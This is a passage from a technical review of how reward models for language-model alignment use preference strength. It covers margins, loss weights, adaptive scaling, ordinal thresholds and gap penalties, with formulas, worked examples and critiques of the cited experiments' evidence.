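The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests with a GPT-4 model as judge, the plain, margin and weighted versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way. All three fell below the starting model's 55.7. The differences between the versions are too small to support the paper's claim that the weighted one gave the best results overall.

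Its best policy, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, reached 85.0 on the same benchmark. The researchers trained that policy's reward model with the weighted loss, then extrapolated the changes training had made to the model's parameters. They trained no comparison policy on the plain or margin reward model, so we can't tell from this result what the weight contributed.

### Steeper weights and less careful ratings

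INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, used much steeper weights. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, its developers had GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen answer was, and gave "slightly better" a weight of 1, "better" 3 and "much better" 10. With those weights, annotators who find one answer much better can outweigh a slight preference for the other answer held by up to 91% of annotators.

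Steep weights also reduce the effective size of the dataset. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of equally noisy observations as (Σw)² / Σw². If the pairs are split equally among three strength categories, weights of 1, 2 and 3 reduce the effective size to 86% of the actual number of pairs, and weights of 1, 3 and 10 reduce it to 59%. A developer who chooses 1, 3 and 10 is assuming that the "much better" pairs are a good deal more informative than the rest.

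*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tested a loss modelled on INF-ORM's. Six experts labelled the answers in about 31,000 role-play examples as good, normal or bad. A pair got a weight of 1 if both answers had the same label, 3 if the labels were adjacent and 10 for good against bad. The weights raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's score on a combined measure of how well it ranked answers from 63.5 to 64.2. When an equal amount of general-domain data was added to the training set, the weights raised the score from 66.3 to 67.9.

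The weighted loss benefited from the experts' quality labels, but the paper's own method, which predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, scored about the same without them (64.3 and 68.1). With the labels, it scored 65.4 and 70.2.

Another test found no consistent benefit. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained two reward models on 80,000 pairs pooled from several public datasets, weighting each pair's loss by the difference between its answers' ratings. On RewardBench, weighting changed the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 72.25 to 72.53 and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 75.24 to 74.84. They suggest that models trained with rating differences may overfit to noise in the ratings.

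The Nvidia experiments fit that explanation. When the researchers computed preference strength from two separate helpfulness ratings, instead of asking annotators to compare the answers directly, the model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.9 and no longer improved on its starting model. Weighting seems to help a little when people judge preference strength carefully, but the evidence is thin because the experiments also differed in model size, data and weights.

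### Scaling the gap inside the logistic function

Some methods that their authors describe in terms of preference strength divide the score gap by a scale τ before it enters the logistic function:

L = −log σ(Δ / τ)

When annotators disagree, the score gap that minimizes the loss is τ · log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the first response. For a 75% majority and τ = 3, that is 3.30. Scaling by τ changes the size of the gap but not its direction, and the gap for an even split stays at zero. Giving every pair the same τ only changes the units of the score, because a model can reach the same loss by multiplying all its scores by τ. τ has to vary between pairs to change how they compare with one another.

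*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* varies it without asking annotators for any strength ratings. Its loss for a pair is

L = −τ · log σ(Δ / τ) + ρτ

where ρ is a fixed negative number. The τ in front is a loss weight, and it cancels the 1/τ that comes from differentiating the inside, so the push is σ(−Δ / τ). At a gap of 5 the plain push is 0.007, but with τ = 5 it is still 0.27.

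Before each update to the reward model, the training code picks the τ that minimises this loss for the pair, within fixed limits. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives

H(σ(Δ / τ)) = −ρ, where H(q) = −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q)

With ρ = −0.5, one of the values the paper plots, the solution is τ = |Δ| / 1.39, so the scale is proportional to the current gap. With the paper's illustrative limits of 0.1 and 5, every correctly ordered pair with a gap between 0.14 and 6.9 gets the same push of 0.20. Under the plain loss, the push falls from 0.47 to 0.001 over that range. The method therefore takes preference strength from the reward model's own scores, and lets a gap that has started to widen keep widening.

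It responds abruptly to disagreement. The paper proves that, for a known share p, the best τ generally sits at one of its two limits. With the same settings, it switches from one limit to the other at an 80% majority. The best gap is 0.11 for a 75% majority and 8.7 for an 85% majority, whereas the plain loss would give 1.10 and 1.73. A network that shares parameters between pairs would blur the jump, but the gap would still be far from tracking agreement smoothly.

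The learned scales carry some information about preference strength. In a summarisation task, the average τ rose with the annotators' stated confidence but stayed between roughly 3.0 and 3.6, while τ for individual pairs ranged from 0.1 to 4.0.

The most useful experiments used three simulated robots, because the simulator provides a true reward that can serve as the gold reward. The researchers generated preference labels from it, trained small reward models and policies over ten random seeds, and measured the policies' true return. When they tuned each method for the highest true return, adaptive scaling raised that return by 6% on HalfCheetah, 9% on Ant and 28% on Hopper. The reward models' accuracy barely changed, and on Hopper it fell from 92.1% to 91.4%.

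The researchers then tuned for accuracy instead. The plain loss's accuracy on Hopper rose to 93.2%, but its policy's return dropped from 1,325 to 745. The return with adaptive scaling also dropped, from 1,692 to 1,135. These results are better evidence about policies than a RewardBench score, and they are another case where accuracy predicted policy performance poorly. But the researchers kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newest behaviour, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a fixed error, and they did not test for reward hacking separately.

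Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat the scale as random. They start from DPO, where a number β multiplies the gap and so plays the part of 1/τ. (This β sits inside the pair loss, although DPO derives it from the KL penalty of the same name.) They replace the fixed β with a distribution learned during training, and average the predicted probability over it:

L = −log E[σ(βΔ)]

All pairs share the distribution, so no pair has its own strength. A wide spread indicates that a single sensitivity fits the dataset poorly.

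The results depended heavily on the distribution's shape. On PRISM, a dataset built to capture differing values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate of 51.1% against its starting model, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The win rate was 59.6% with a log-normal distribution and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where annotators' preferences should vary less, the log-normal distribution improved slightly on DPO's 69.3%, but the gamma distribution lowered the win rate to 58.2%. The gamma distribution also lowered a second model's win rate, from 71.6% to 54.9%.

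Imai and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for ordinary DPO but let MixDPO adjust its average β, so some of MixDPO's gain may come from a better average β. The same doubt applies to their finding that MixDPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected answers across demographic groups. A smaller β requires a wider gap to express the same preference, so the gap can widen without the model fitting anyone's preferences better.

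### The weight that the plain loss already applies

Even with w = 1 for every pair, the plain loss does not treat pairs equally. Xie and colleagues trace this to the layer that produces the score. The network turns each answer into a vector h, and the last layer computes r = v · h + b, where v and b are learned. For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to v has length

σ(−Δ) · ‖h_c − h_r‖

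The first factor is the usual push from the loss. The second is the distance between the two answers' internal representations, which acts as an unintended weight on the pair's loss. An upper bound with the same form holds for the rest of the network, assuming the network's sensitivities change smoothly.

One example is a pair of programs that should return a number's largest prime factor. They are identical except that the wrong one tests whether n is prime where it should test j. A person who notices the error would call the correct program much better, but the two programs' representations are likely to be close together. The representations of a refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request are much further apart.

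Suppose the distances are 2 for the programs and 10 for the safety pair, and both gaps are zero. The last-layer gradients then have lengths 1 and 5. A step in v changes a pair's gap in proportion to the distance squared, so counting only the last layer, the safety pair's gap grows 25 times as fast.

Their correction, NormBT, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, gives each pair the weight

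w = μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distances and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If μ is 6, the programs get a weight of 3 and the safety pair 0.6, and both gradients now have length 3. The safety pair's gap still grows faster, but by a factor of 5 instead of 25. Training treats w as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise the network could lower its loss just by moving the two representations apart.

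NormBT scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than the plain loss on RewardBench in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. The gains were largest on reasoning questions, where the paired answers tend to be most alike. On the pooled dataset, reasoning accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.7 for the smaller model and from 71.7 to 76.9 for the larger. Xie and colleagues also repeated one comparison with five random seeds and found an average gain of 1.46 points, with an uncertainty of 0.61, which is better statistical support than the strength weights have.

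Without the running average, the smaller model's score fell to 67.8, well below the plain loss's 72.3. The method can also amplify noise, because two answers that are close together may be near-duplicates with no real difference in quality. The researchers had removed pairs with identical ratings, which reduces that problem.

Combining strength weights with NormBT did not improve on NormBT alone. The smaller model scored 72.5 with strength weights alone, 73.6 with NormBT alone and 73.4 with both. A strength weight can even reinforce the imbalance if answers of very different quality also tend to have distant representations.

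In one experiment, Xie and colleagues tested more than pair accuracy. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled up to 402 answers, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and scored it with a larger reward model as the gold reward. Answers selected with NormBT earned higher gold scores than those selected with the plain, margin and strength-weighted losses. Selecting from hundreds of answers makes a reward model's errors more likely to affect the result. But the gold model was trained on the same collection of preferences, so it may share some of those errors, and the researchers left training a policy against NormBT's scores to future work.

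## Where can preference strength come from, and can its effect be learned?

Most preference datasets record only which answer won, so a developer who wants to use preference strength has to find it somewhere else. Researchers have tried votes, response times, other reward models and the model being trained, but these sources do not all measure the same thing.

### Three quantities called strength

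Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a two-year-old. One answer gives the right dose under a clear heading, and the other gives ten times that dose in a dense paragraph. Ten annotators without medical training compare the answers. Nine prefer the one with the right dose, mostly because it is easier to read, and each of the nine is only slightly sure.

"Preference strength" can refer to the difference in quality between two responses, each annotator's confidence, or the agreement among annotators, and one of these can be high while another is low. Suppose the wrong answer to a question could destroy a child's liver. The difference in quality is enormous, but each annotator has low confidence, even though agreement is 90%. With two poems in different styles, every reader may have a strong and confident preference while readers as a group split evenly.

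Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the reward gap depends on how strongly annotators agree, because the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the vote, which is 2.20 for the paracetamol pair. Annotators for Llama 2 and HelpSteer2 also rated the difference in quality, although they could only rate differences they noticed. This difference matters most for reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to maximise an average score. If a tenfold overdose lowers the score no more than a typo does, training won't discourage the overdose any more than the typo.

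### Votes from people and from models

The most direct way to measure agreement is to ask several people. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, turn n votes on a pair into a margin,

m = |a − n/2| / (n/2)

where a is the number of votes for one of the answers. Ten votes that split 5 to 5 give a margin of 0, a split of 8 to 2 gives 0.6, and unanimity gives 1. Collecting ten human votes on every pair in an existing dataset would cost too much, so they sampled ten judgements per pair from Llama 3 70B instead. Ten samples from one model mostly show how sure that model is, which makes them closer to one annotator's confidence than to agreement among people.

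The formula also ignores which answer the votes favour. If all ten votes contradict the human label, m is still 1, and the loss pushes for a wider gap in favour of the answer that received no votes.

To test the margin, Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On pairs from the four datasets used in training, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose only from 0.734 to 0.749. On 50 pairs from two other datasets, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. A correlation measured on 50 pairs has a standard error of about 0.12, so this gain is at most weak evidence of an improvement. They did not train a policy.

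A margin is also an odd choice for predicting the share of people who prefer an answer. Training on the share itself would make the best reward gap equal to the log-odds, which is 1.39 for an 8 to 2 split. With a margin of 0.6 on a single label, no finite gap is best.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* gets its votes from reward models. The researchers trained ten of them on the same pairs in different random orders, and took the average of their ten score gaps as the pair's strength:

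μ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, μ was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those pairs, contrary to the labels they had been trained on. Among the examples the paper prints, the highest μ is 9.16, for a request for a singer's home address where the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies. For two nearly interchangeable replies to a request for a running routine, μ is 0.0027.

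The researchers then had GPT-4 label a validation set. Its labels matched the original ones for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest μ, 54.4% of those with μ near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest μ. So when all ten models score the rejected response well above the chosen one, the label is usually wrong, at least by GPT-4's judgement. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest μ did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping those labels made the same pairs useful for training.

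A high μ indicates that a pair is easy for this kind of model to tell apart, but not necessarily that the difference in quality is large. A refusal, for example, is easy to distinguish from a compliant answer whether or not the request was dangerous. When the researchers trained only on the tenth of pairs with the highest μ, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose. They suggest that the model had learned surface patterns.

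They also used μ as a margin. (The paper's formula, presumably by mistake, puts μ outside the logistic function, where it would not affect training.) Since μ can be negative, the margin can nearly remove a pair's effect on training. At equal scores, a pair with μ = −5.86 has a gradient of magnitude σ(−5.86) = 0.003 instead of 0.50. On the top tenth of the data, the margin alone helped only slightly because those gaps were already wide. The researchers trained policies with PPO and report steadier training and better final results from reward models that used their methods. Those methods include flipping and softening labels, so the margin may explain only part of the improvement.

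### Response times and stated strength

People tend to answer faster when they have a clear preference, so an annotator's response time could indicate preference strength without extra annotation. But some annotators are quicker than others, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

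The loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. Each item in the ranking is a whole comparison, and its score is the gap Δ. An anchor with a fixed score of 0 goes at the bottom, so that ranking a comparison above it means giving the chosen answer the higher score. For one stronger comparison with gap Δ_s and one weaker with gap Δ_w, the loss is

L = −log [exp(Δ_s) / (exp(Δ_s) + exp(Δ_w) + 1)] − log [exp(Δ_w) / (exp(Δ_w) + 1)]

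The second term is the plain loss on the weaker comparison. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(Δ_s) turns the first term into

−log σ(Δ_s − m), with m = log(1 + exp(Δ_w))

which is a margin loss whose margin is slightly larger than the weaker comparison's gap. If both gaps are 1, the margin is 1.31. Training then widens the stronger gap with a push of 0.58, against 0.27 under the plain loss. It also narrows the weaker gap, with a net push of 0.15, because gradients flow through m as well.

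The researchers used the method to compare sources of preference strength on the same data, MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each comparison and marked their preference as slight or clear. They repeated each training run with 30 random seeds. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, ranking by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points over the plain loss. Ranking by stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times also included writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

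The RewardBench 2 results don't show that agreement is the best guide to how much better an answer is, because the benchmark tests only whether a model scores the right answer higher. A label that four people support is more likely to be right than a label from one, so agreement may have helped by identifying reliable labels. Stated strength was also at a disadvantage, because it had only two levels and most pairs of comparisons could be ranked only if their levels differed.

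*ResponseRank* trained policies only on small control tasks (three simulated robots and a driving simulator), and did not train a language-model policy. The strength signal for these tasks came from the simulator's true returns, which are far cleaner than anything an annotator provides. The policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the uncertainty.

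### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Annotators who agree on which answer is better may still use a rating scale differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* replaces the scale with a comparison. An annotator sees two judged pairs, which can come from different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The loss for the stronger one is

L = −log σ(Δ_s − m), with m = the weaker pair's gap, limited to between 0 and a fixed maximum

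Training treats m as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The resulting margin is almost the same as the one *ResponseRank* produces, but here the weaker pair gets no gradient from the comparison.

The researchers applied the loss to DPO, so every experiment trained a policy, and each gap came from that policy's own probabilities. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the answers. They compared score differences to decide which preference was stronger, then discarded the scores.

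The method of pairing preferences mattered a great deal. "Iterative" sampling used every preference equally often as the stronger member of a pair, each time against a weaker one. "Random" sampling drew two preferences at random and labelled them, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others was the stronger member about 90% of the time, and one stronger than only 10% was the stronger member about 10% of the time. Since only the stronger member gets a gradient, random sampling implicitly weights the first preference's loss about nine times as heavily as the second's.

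The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over six seeds. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the policy's implicit reward orders correctly. The win rate is against ordinary DPO, judged by UltraRM, a larger reward model.

| Training method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | (reference) |
| Margin from the original scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
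| Loss weight from the original scores | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling gained almost nine points of accuracy by getting more weak preferences right, although it got more strong ones wrong. It produced worse text than random sampling, which was no more accurate than ordinary DPO. The researchers suggest that iterative sampling overfitted to noisy weak preferences. Its text was still better than ordinary DPO's, so the result does not show that learning weak preferences makes a policy worse than leaving strength out.

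The gain in accuracy may have had nothing to do with strength, because the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly when the researchers replaced the strength labels with coin flips. But the win rates of both versions fell, which is better evidence that the labels carried useful information about text quality.

UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it might share the dataset's faults, but an independent reward model ranked the methods in the same order. Random sampling's lead over the score-based margin is within the table's uncertainty. The lead was clearer in a smaller experiment where GPT-4.1 compared the preferences directly. With 5,000 training pairs, random sampling had a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for the margin. GPT-4.1's choices matched the order implied by the original scores only 75.4% of the time, so either noisy labels are good enough or some of the mismatches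 were errors in the scores. The loss weight had the highest accuracy in that experiment, 64.0%, but the lowest win rate, 50.7%.

These figures all describe finished policies, so they do not show whether quality fell at some point while the implicit reward kept rising, which is what a researcher would look for when testing for reward hacking.

### Margins computed during training

A margin can also come from the reward model's own scores during training, with no extra labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) uses the average reward gap in each training batch. Pairs with a gap below the average get that average as their margin, and the rest get the plain loss.

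This reverses Llama 2's approach, which gave near-ties no margin. A batch average applies the margin only to pairs with below-average gaps, so it tends to make all gaps alike. If the average is 4, a pair with a gap of 3.9 gets a push of 0.52 and a pair with a gap of 4.1 gets 0.02. Any pair below the average gets a push above 0.5, however large the average has become, so the growth of scores is limited less than usual.

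The method raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on Anthropic's data. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gained an average of 0.4 points. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, but they did sample up to 256 answers per prompt and keep the one the reward model scored highest. In one set of these tests, even with the margin, the win rate peaked at 64 answers with a small reward model and at 8 with a larger one, then levelled off or fell slightly.

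Role-play is hard to judge, and expert labels for it are scarce. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, therefore take a margin from the reward model's ability to write. They keep the layer that predicts the next word and ask how probable it finds each answer:

M = log π(chosen answer) − log π(rejected answer)

M, the act-adaptive margin, is large when the model gives the chosen answer a much higher probability than the rejected one, and negative when the rejected answer is more probable. The formula as printed adds up log-probabilities over all the words, so making a rejected answer 30 words longer makes the margin much larger, whatever the answer's quality. Averaging over words would remove most of that effect. A small language-modelling term in the loss keeps the model from losing its ability to generate text.

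With the margin and the extra term, a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human judges on a character's knowledge 68.6% of the time, up from 56.5% with the plain loss. With the margin alone, agreement was 65.0%, so the margin accounts for most of the gain. But the plain model was a weak baseline, scoring 50.8% on characters it had not seen in training, about the same as guessing.

Fang and colleagues also used DPO to train policies on pairs that the reward model had ranked. On the CharacterEval benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 3.25 before this training, 3.26 after training with the plain reward model, and 3.58 after training with the reward model that used the margin. A 32-billion-parameter policy scored 3.51 with the plain reward model and 3.73 with the margin. In a separate human evaluation, people compared the larger policy with other companies' models but not with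 a policy trained on plain rewards.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, want the margin to reflect how hard a pair is. For a chosen answer i and a rejected answer j, they define a cost

C = γ · S + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(Δ))

where S is the similarity of the two answers' internal representations, Δ is their current score gap and γ is usually 0.5. Two answers with a similarity of 0.95 and a gap of 0.1 have a cost of 0.71. With a similarity of 0.3 and a gap of 4, the cost is 0.16. So the margin should be widest for answers that look alike and have nearly equal scores. That suits the prime-factor programs from the previous section, which differ by one variable. It suits two paraphrases badly, because there the small gap is correct.

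The final step weakens the link between a pair's own cost and its margin. The method uses optimal transport to match all the chosen answers in a batch to all the rejected ones at the lowest total cost, and a chosen answer's margin is the cost of its matches. Because this matching avoids high-cost matches, an answer that closely resembles its own rejected partner will mostly be matched with answers to other prompts. Its margin then depends on what else is in the batch.

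The accuracy results are mixed. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on 40,000 pairs scored 74.1 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a constant margin of 1, though the baseline scores come from an earlier paper. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Skywork's preference data scored 92.1, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's own reward model. Training Skywork's model further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4, but there was no matching run of further training on the plain loss, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the margin.

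Li and colleagues tested the effects of optimising the score more thoroughly than most. They sampled up to about 400 answers to each of 300 prompts, kept the highest-scoring one, and graded it with a larger reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. With several of the other losses, the gold reward stopped rising or fell once they sampled more than about 20 answers. With APLOT it kept rising. This is evidence on over-optimisation, but the gold model also comes from Skywork and may share errors with reward models trained on Skywork's data. They also trained a policy with PPO. It averaged 58.6 over nine benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, against 56.9 for a policy trained on Skywork's reward model and 55.7 before training. That comparison used only the finished policies.

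### Does a model that sets its own margins reinforce its errors?

If a reward model wrongly favours long answers, a margin derived from its own scores might make it favour them more.

In the extreme case, the margin m equals the model's own current reward gap Δ, treated as a constant. The push to widen the gap is then σ(m − Δ) = σ(0) = 0.5 for every pair. The plain loss pushes harder on pairs in the wrong order, but with this margin they get the same push as a pair with a gap of 5. Gaps that are already wide therefore keep growing. The label still sets the direction of the push, so the margin can slow the correction of an error but can't train the model towards the error.

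The table compares two pairs under different designs. The model ranks one pair wrongly, with a gap of −2, and the other correctly, with a gap of 2.

| Source of the margin | Margins used | Push at a gap of −2 | Push at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Ten frozen models that agree with this one | −2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Act-adaptive margin that matches the gap | −2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
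| Batch average of 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| APLOT's cost for the pair itself, similarity 0.9 | 0.89 and 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The objection is valid but minor for this design. Averaging ten models removes errors caused by the order of the training data, but not errors that all ten share, and all ten are trained on the same data. However, the ten models stay frozen, so their errors feed into the new model only once and don't compound. Judging by GPT-4's labels, the ten models also seem to be usually right when they contradict an original label.

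The act-adaptive margin depends on which answer the model would write, not on the scores, so it is less circular than it looks. An error in the scores can affect the margin only through the parameters that both layers share. The bigger danger is that the margin gives extra support to fluent, predictable answers whether or not they are better.

*ChARM* also comes closest to a direct test. In its self-evolution procedure, the reward model adds its score gap to the act-adaptive margin, uses the total to pick pairs from an unlabelled pool, and trains on them. With 2,250 labelled pairs at the start, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. With 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. Fang and colleagues think the model overfitted to noise in the added data. This is a harsher test than using the margin alone, because the procedure also chooses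 the training data. Still, it shows that a model's confidence in its own judgements can stop being useful within a few rounds.

When preferences are compared with each other, outside labels determine which pair has the stronger preference, and the model determines only how much stronger it is. Feedback can still occur, because a wider gap on one pair becomes a larger margin for another. The researchers encountered this feedback when the margin had no cap. The loss fluctuated and could explode, so they added a cap and computed margins from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

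The circularity objection mostly doesn't apply to the batch average and APLOT, which push harder where the model's ranking contradicts the label. Their weakness is label noise. If the gap is −2 because the annotator mislabelled the pair, they push the model harder towards the error. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting 20% of the labels in a training set of 20,000 pairs. Average accuracy on three test sets was 76.2% with APLOT, 74.0% with a constant margin and 72.4% with the plain loss. So random corruption doesn't seem to be a serious problem. A consistent bias among annotators could be worse, because the errors would not cancel out.

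### Fitting thresholds to the rating scale

When annotators have rated preference strength, a developer still has to choose a number for each rating. Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and loss weights provide no basis for deciding whether "much better" should count two or three times as much as "slightly better", and that the numbers need retuning whenever the scale changes. Their 2026 framework learns these numbers from the ratings using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories.

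The idea is to divide the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each rating. A seven-point scale, from "much worse" through a tie to "much better", needs six thresholds. If a rating covers the interval from a to b, its probability is

P(rating) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

and the loss is −log P for the rating the annotator gave. The lowest interval starts at minus infinity and the highest ends at plus infinity, so the seven probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with the negative ones as their mirror image. A gap of 1 then gives a 12% chance of "much better", 26% of "better", 24% of "slightly better", 20% of a tie and 18% of some rating in the other direction.

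This changes the push in a way that no margin or weight can. Differentiating the loss gives

dL/dΔ = 1 − σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)

which is zero at the midpoint of the interval. A pair rated "slightly better" therefore has a best gap of 1, even if every annotator gives it that rating. At a gap of 0, training widens the gap with a push of 0.44. At a gap of 3, it narrows it with a push of 0.74, where a margin of 1 would still be widening it. Only the top rating has no upper limit. In this model a rating of "slightly better" is evidence that the gap is small, which every loss described so far throws away.

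The same section covers soft labels, which replace the certain label with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest rating and 65% for the weakest. With those values, the loss is lowest at reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.62. Soft labels limit the gap, but only by treating a rating of quality as if it were a share of votes, and the developer made up those shares.

Training fits the thresholds and the scores together, and a penalty on the thresholds keeps both from growing without limit. After training, the chosen answers in held-out pairs mostly scored between 0 and 2, and the rejected ones between −1 and −2. Instead of picking a margin for each rating, the developer picks the size of the penalty, which sets the scale of the scores.

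Afsharrad and colleagues compared three versions of their method with a margin, a loss weight and soft labels on the same twelve combinations of base model, dataset and benchmark. The version with mirror-image thresholds came first in seven and averaged 71.1% accuracy across all twelve, against 69.4% for the loss weight, 69.1% for the margin and 66.8% for soft labels. But the version that learned all six thresholds separately averaged 67.6%, and the one with a different threshold loss averaged 68.0%, both below the hand-set margin. These results support only one version of the method and come from a single random seed, so they don't yet show that learned thresholds beat hand-set numbers in general.

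The method is better at predicting annotators' ratings, which is what it was built to do. In the earlier test on held-out ratings, it came within one level of the annotator's rating 72.5% of the time, against about half for the frozen margin model and 37.1% for a frozen model trained with the loss weight. It also performed well when the researchers shifted every rating by one level, because the thresholds could move to compensate. It still overfits somewhat, since it predicted the exact rating for 60.2% of the training pairs, about twice the share for the held-out ones.

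The paper's comparison of error sizes needs a correction for scale. The ordinal model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than the model trained with the plain loss, and the average score gap on its errors was 87% smaller (0.50 rather than 3.83). The researchers argue that confident errors are especially harmful in reinforcement learning. But dividing all of a model's scores by seven would shrink these gaps about as much without changing any rankings, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores in a narrow range. A fair comparison would divide the gap on each model's errors by that model's typical gap. The researchers trained no policy, so they did not test whether smaller gaps on errors lead to less reward hacking.

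## What happens when large score gaps are penalised?

Most of the losses described so far let the gap on a clear pair grow without limit. A disparity coefficient λ stops this by adding a cost that rises with the square of the gap:

L = −log σ(Δ) + λΔ²

As the gap grows, the first term's push fades and the second term's pull back towards zero strengthens. Setting the slope to zero gives the point where they balance:

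σ(−Δ) = 2λΔ

With λ = 0.01, the plain loss's push to widen the gap balances the penalty's pull to narrow it at a gap of 2.82, where both are 0.056. That is the best gap even if every annotator agrees. With λ = 0.1, the best gap is 1.18. A tenfold increase in λ cuts the gap by only a little more than half because the push from the plain loss grows quickly as the gap narrows.

A small λ may have little effect in a short training run. In the earlier example, where one pair's gap could move freely, the plain loss took the gap to 2.90 by t = 20 and to 5.28 by t = 200. A penalty with λ = 0.01 would barely change the gap at t = 20 but would nearly halve it at t = 200.

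### A margin and a penalty on the same pair

If the loss also has a margin, the balance condition becomes

σ(m − Δ) = 2λΔ

and the best gap for a pair with unanimous labels depends on both coefficients:

| λ | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 5.50 | 7.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 3.57 | 5.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

At λ = 0.01, a margin of 3 raises the best gap from 2.82 to 5.16. The two coefficients have opposite effects on the gap, and on a single pair they can almost cancel. A margin of 3 with λ = 0.1 gives a gap of 2.78, close to the 2.82 from no margin with λ = 0.01.

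Margins and the penalty can still be useful together across a whole dataset. The penalty stops the scores from growing, which would otherwise make a margin matter less and less. At λ = 0.1, near-ties with no margin settle at a gap of 1.18, and clear pairs with a margin of 3 settle at 2.78, which is 2.4 times as wide. At λ = 0.001, the ratio is only 1.5. So λ mostly sets the scale of the scores, and the margins set how much the gaps differ within that scale.

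A penalty also gives loss weights a lasting effect on unanimous pairs. If w multiplies only the logistic term, tripling w has the same effect on the best gap as dividing λ by three. At λ = 0.01, increasing w from 1 to 3 raises the best gap from 2.82 to 3.68. If the training code also multiplies the penalty by w, the best gap stays at 2.82.

When a share p of annotators prefer answer A, the best gap solves p − σ(Δ) = 2λΔ.

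| Share preferring A | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.82 | 1.18 |

Penalising large score gaps makes the scores understate agreement, the opposite of a margin's effect. The gap shrinks proportionally more when agreement is higher. At λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the gap by 45% for a 60% majority and by 58% for a 90% majority.

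### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older way to get a finite gap. It gives every pair the same soft label, as if each label had a small chance ε of being wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

The best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1.

Since log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ, the same loss can be written as

L = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

so label smoothing is also a gap penalty, but a linear one. Choosing ε = 0.056 gives the same best gap as λ = 0.01. The two differ away from that point. At a gap of 10, smoothing pulls the gap back with a force of 0.056 and the squared penalty with a force of 0.20.

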